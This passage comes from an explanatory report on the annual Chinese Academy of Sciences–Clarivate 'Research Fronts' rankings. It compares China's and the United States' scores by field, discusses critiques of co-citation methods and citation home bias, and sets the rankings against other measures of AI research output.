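China's rank did not fall in any field. Its rise in ecology is plausible, because it had trailed the United States by only 1.53 points in 2024. Its result in the social sciences is much less stable. China narrowly led that field in 2023, fell well behind the United States in 2024, by 6.94 to 20.77, and was first again in 2025. The choice of fronts is probably the reason, as with China's earlier swings in clinical medicine. For example, the 2024 list included a front on social causes of health inequality, on which the United States scored 3.63 and China 0.02. The only social science front in which China ranked first that year was on generative AI in education.

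### Plans for the 2026 edition

The next edition is due in Beijing on the morning of 9 December 2026. According to an announcement on a Chinese science news site, 科学网's *2026研究前沿发布暨研讨会* (2026), the producers analysed 14,337 fronts, about 500 more than in 2025. They selected ten hot fronts in each of the eleven fields and 13 emerging fronts, 123 in all. The edition will also assess the contributions and potential of countries including China, the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan.

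## How the reports were received and what critics of the method say

Most news coverage of the reports comes from Chinese state media. CGTN's *China issues reports on 2024 research hotspots and emerging frontiers* (2024), which used material from the news agency Xinhua, gave the number of fronts on which each country came first and quoted only the president of CASISD. Yan (2024) reported in China Daily's *China, US tops global scientific research fields* that China and the United States together led 88% of the fronts. Li (2025) wrote in *China narrows US' scientific research lead* that the United States had "only a marginal edge" overall. Readers could not check this because the announcements of the 2025 edition gave no scores. The edge was not marginal in 2024, when the American score was 27% higher than China's.

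Coverage outside mainland China seems thin. *China reclaims No 1 physics research spot from US* (Peng, 2024), published in the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post, covered the 2024 edition and called it "an annual Chinese report". Research Information, a British trade magazine, covered the 2014 edition, when the Chinese partner was new. Chinese university libraries also share the reports with their readers. For example, the library of Xi'an University of Science and Technology hosts the full companion report for 2024.

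Emmanuel Thiveaud, a vice-president of Clarivate, told China Daily that the reports can guide research and inform policymakers. Yang Fan of CASISD said the 2024 edition could serve as a strategic reference for national innovation. Neither named a decision that had depended on the reports.

The clearest documented use is of the data behind the annual list rather than the list itself. *Empirical analysis of recent temporal dynamics of research fields* (Bornmann and Haunschild, 2022) reports that a 2017 study used Clarivate's research fronts to check, after the fact, whether the European Research Council, a European Union funding body, was really supporting frontier research. There seems to be no public example of a ministry or funding agency using the list to decide what to support.

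### The physics headline

Peng's headline about physics was correct, but China led the United States by only 12.90 points to 12.81, and each country came first on five of the ten fronts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Clarivate called the difference negligible.

| Physics, 2024 | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| Share of core papers | 4.08 | 4.37 |
| Share of citing papers | 3.99 | 2.30 |
| Share of citations to core papers | 3.42 | 4.94 |
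| Share of citations to citing papers | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| Heat index | 12.90 | 12.81 |

The United States had more of the core papers and many more of the citations to them, but China offset this lead by publishing more of the papers that cited the core papers.

The order in physics also depended on which ten fronts the producers chose. China was far ahead on a method of sending encryption keys with quantum signals (2.16 to 0.51), and the United States was far ahead on the search for axions, hypothetical particles that might make up dark matter (1.95 to 0.19). If the producers had left out any one of the five fronts that China led, the United States would have come first.

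A single paper could have had the same effect. The front on very small light-emitting diodes had 15 core papers. An American co-author on one more of them would have added 1/15 to the American share of core papers and, if that paper had an average number of citations, another 1/15 to the share of citations. Together, these additions come to about 0.13 points, more than the 0.09 that separated the two countries.

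### Why fronts appear late

Researchers have published little criticism of these particular reports. Bornmann and Haunschild, who work at the Max Planck Society in Germany, come closest. They describe the reports as one of the most prominent attempts to track research fields and note that the citation windows are very short. They then give three reasons for not using citations to find promising fields, which apply to citation methods in general:

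- The newest papers have had no time to collect citations.
- Citations from the first few years are a poor guide to a paper's long-term importance.
- Innovative papers do not always attract many citations, especially at first.

Generative AI illustrates the first problem. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the first front on generative AI, about its use in education, appeared in the November 2024 edition. Fronts on large language models in medicine followed in December 2025. Over 130,000 articles in English on large language models were published from 2019 to 2024, according to *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research.

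Part of this delay is specific to co-citation. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) points out that co-citation suits older papers and excludes recent ones that nobody has cited yet. Bibliographic coupling can link two papers as soon as they come out.

Other methods have trouble with new topics too. Salatino (2018), in *Early Detection of Research Trends*, found that existing approaches generally assumed that a topic was already fairly popular. Salatino's alternative looks for an increase in the pace of collaboration between established research areas, which often happens before a new topic emerges. It outperformed four other approaches in a test on 1,408 topics that first appeared between 2000 and 2011. Such a method can give earlier warning, but the topics it predicts may never develop, whereas a research front at least shows that other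 scientists have already used the work.

The second problem affects some fronts more than others. Bornmann and Haunschild give three years as the minimum citation window. In the 2024 edition, the core papers of the information science fronts were on average about three and a half to five years old when the data ended. The core papers of the emerging fronts were at most about a year and a half old, so their citation counts are much weaker evidence of lasting importance.

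Bornmann and Haunschild also object that clusters change as new papers enter the database, and that outsiders cannot easily follow how analysts produced them. The explainable AI front, for example, went from four core papers to 17 in a year. Bornmann and Haunschild instead counted publications per year in 80 sections of a chemistry database, where human indexers assign each paper to a section. This method is easier to understand, but it measures growth only in existing categories, so it could miss a new specialty within or between them.

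### Missing conference papers

ESI draws only on journals, more than 11,000 of them. This is a particular problem for AI, where researchers also publish much of their work at conferences and on arXiv, a website for papers that may not have been peer reviewed. A paper that appears only in those places cannot become a core paper, however influential it is.

Some important AI research does reach journals. Google DeepMind published its AlphaFold results in *Nature*, and protein structure prediction became one of the most cited fronts. Engineers who apply AI to wireless networks or fault diagnosis also often publish in journals, so the journal rule probably favours applied engineering over basic machine learning. That may have helped China in 2024, when it led on both of those engineering subjects, but Chinese researchers also publish many conference papers, so the overall effect on the comparison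 is unclear.

ETO's Map of Science covers hundreds of millions of publications and groups articles that often cite each other. ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* looked for clusters with at least 2,000 new articles in five years and a higher proportion of recent articles than at least 90% of other clusters. Only 39 of nearly 86,000 clusters qualified, and 21 of those were about AI. A smaller share of the fronts in the 2024 edition of Research Fronts, 16 of 125, were about machine learning or neural networks.

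Several of ETO's 21 clusters were about safety and security, including gender bias in language models, ways to fool facial recognition, and models that leak their training data. No front title in the 2023 or 2024 edition mentions AI safety. Conference papers are one possible reason for the difference. Another is that ETO selected clusters by size and growth, whereas the producers of *Research Fronts* choose ten hot fronts from each broad field, which limits how many can be about AI.

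### Do Chinese researchers cite each other too much?

Half of the heat index comes from citations, so a country scores higher if its researchers favour citing domestic work. Domestic citations can also help a paper into the top 1%, and so into the core of a front. The index does not adjust for this.

Two recent studies disagree about how serious the problem is. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) studied 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021. They found that 57.2% of citations to Chinese articles came from China, while 37.1% of citations to American articles came from the United States.

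Large countries naturally cite themselves more, because they write more of the world's papers. Qiu and colleagues therefore defined home bias as:

home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of the world's publications

China's home bias was 42.3 percentage points, the largest of any major country, compared with 15.9 for the United States. China's bias had grown from 28.5 points for articles published in 2000. When the researchers removed the excess home citations, China fell from second place in total citations to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

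Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*. To estimate the share of home citations expected by chance, they randomly rewired the citations between more than 44 million Web of Science papers ten times. They kept each paper's number of references and citations the same, as well as the publication years on both sides of each link. China's actual share was above 50% and rising, but the ratio of the actual to the expected share had been falling and was comparatively low among the five countries they studied.

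Much of the disagreement about the trend may come from whether bias is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a country writes 5% of the world's papers and gets 20% of its citations from home. Later it writes 25% of the papers and gets 50% of its citations from home. The difference has grown from 15 to 25 percentage points, but the ratio has halved from 4 to 2. A ratio also makes large countries look less biased, since a country that writes 25% of the papers can never have a ratio above 4, even if all its citations come from home.

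The difference is the more relevant measure for the heat index, because the index adds up shares of citations. Some of the excess may be legitimate. Deng and colleagues point out that when a country leads a field, much of the best work to cite is its own. But Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on related topics.

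A third study, *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas* (2024), fits better with a growing bias in China. It found that the country's preference for its own papers fell between 2004 and 2010 and then rose sharply up to 2017. All of the 49 most productive countries preferred their own papers.

Foreign citations can be biased too. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese Scientific Giants?*, a separate study of chemistry by Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, found that American researchers cited Chinese scientists' articles 28% less often than articles of similar quality from other countries. Removing domestic citations from the heat index would therefore correct only one of the two biases.

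Deliberate manipulation is a separate concern, and Clarivate screens for it in its annual list of highly cited researchers. According to *Highly Cited Researchers 2026* (2026), analysts look for extreme self-citation, implausibly large numbers of papers, and researchers who get more than half of their citations from co-authors. The checks have had some effect. Retraction Watch reported in *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* that about 60% of the previous year's researchers stayed on the 2025 list, compared with the usual 70%.

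Those checks apply to individual researchers, and the published method for the heat index describes no similar checks. Analysts may notice a suspicious front when they review the list, but readers cannot tell how often this happens.

### The producers' interests

CASISD and the National Science Library are parts of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so they help to rank their own country and, in the detailed accounts of some fronts, their own institution. The Academy also has a public reputation to maintain in such rankings. It came first among institutions in Clarivate's 2026 list of highly cited researchers, with 264 awards, and China Science Daily put that result in its headline. Deng and Ma, who defended Chinese citation habits, also work at the National Science Library.

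Clarivate has a commercial interest because it sells databases to research institutions, including Chinese ones. Thiveaud praised China's "tremendous progress" when the 2025 edition came out.

The best reply to this objection is that the results do not always favour China. The United States has come first overall in every edition with published scores, and the 2024 companion report describes China's gap in clinical medicine as very large. The formula is also public. The analysts' choice of fronts leaves more room for bias, because a single front can decide which country leads in a close field such as physics, but there is no evidence that they have chosen fronts to favour China. The producers could largely settle the question by scoring countries on all the fronts in the database (13,318 in 2024) and publishing the results.

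### Would another method be more accurate?

Other citation methods have outperformed co-citation in the main comparisons. Boyack and Klavans (2010), in *Co‐citation analysis, bibliographic coupling, and direct citation*, grouped 2,153,769 biomedical articles from 2004 to 2008 in several ways and found that bibliographic coupling represented the research front more accurately than co-citation.

Five years later, in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, Klavans and Boyack (2015) tested the methods on a different task. They wanted a stable map of all scientific topics, including older work, instead of a picture of current activity. They took articles with at least 100 references and assumed that each was a thorough account of one topic. A good method should therefore place most of each article's references in a few clusters. Direct citation, which links a paper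 to the papers it cites, did this better than co-citation or bibliographic coupling.

Combining citations with the words in papers may work better still. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) describes a 2020 test, also by Boyack and Klavans, in which a mix of direct citation and text similarity gave the most accurate clusters of nine million biomedical documents.

Co-citation became the standard partly because early computers were weak. Klavans and Boyack estimate that clustering a single year of data by direct citation in the early 1970s would have involved nearly 400,000 papers, which was impossible at the time. Small and Griffith instead selected 1,832 highly cited papers and grouped 1,310 of them into 115 clusters. They chose single-link clustering because it was simple to run. Researchers have since clustered more than 43 million documents by direct citation, so computing power is no longer a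 good reason to prefer co-citation.

None of these studies tested the ESI fronts themselves, with their 1% cut and limit of 50 core papers. The studies give reason to doubt that the fronts have the best possible boundaries, but they do not show how often a core paper is in the wrong front. Such errors would matter most in small fronts, where each paper has a large effect on the country scores.

### Other measures of China and the United States

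Other measures put China anywhere from well behind the United States to far ahead of it.

| Measure | Period | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat index, all fields | Papers from 2018 to 2023 | 152.19 points | 193.69 points |
| Heat index, information science | Papers from 2018 to 2023 | 17.45 points | 12.17 points |
| Clarivate: awards to highly cited researchers, all fields | 11 years, 2026 list | 20.9% | 36.8% |
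| ETO: articles on autonomy (self-driving and multi-agent systems) | 2019 to 2024 | 19% | 18% |
| ETO: most cited 10% of articles on autonomy | 2019 to 2024 | about 26% | about 26% |
| ETO: articles on AI in medicine | 2019 to 2024 | 15% | 21% |

Clarivate's list is the least favourable to China, which received 1,484 awards while the United States received 2,606. The list covers 11 years of papers, so it counts years when China produced less influential research. It also counts Hong Kong's 147 awards separately and assigns each researcher to one main country, whereas the heat index gives full credit to every country on a joint paper. China has been catching up on this measure too. Its share was 7.9% in 2018, when the American share was 43.3%. The list contains little information about AI, since only 118 of its 7,090 awards were in computer science.

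ETO's figures are closer to AI research itself, and they vary by topic much as the heat index does. They cover only articles in English, which probably lowers China's share.

The most favourable result for China comes from a 2025 study by Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research technology company Digital Science. According to Ellis's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025), China published as much AI research in 2024 as the United States, Britain and the European Union combined, and received more than 40% of the world's citations to AI research. The British magazine Times Higher Education covered the study on the day it came out, in *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025).

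Hook counted AI publications in general, not just those connected to a small set of highly cited papers. The nearest equivalent in the heat index is the share of citing papers, where China also had a very large lead over the United States, at 5.51 to 1.89 in information science in 2024.

The definition of AI also makes a large difference. Hook's study found about 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024. ETO counted nearly 200,000 English-language articles on AI in medicine alone between 2019 and 2024, and estimated that these were roughly 10% of all AI articles in English, which implies more than 300,000 AI articles a year. Hook therefore used a much narrower definition, and China's share may differ between the two sets of papers.
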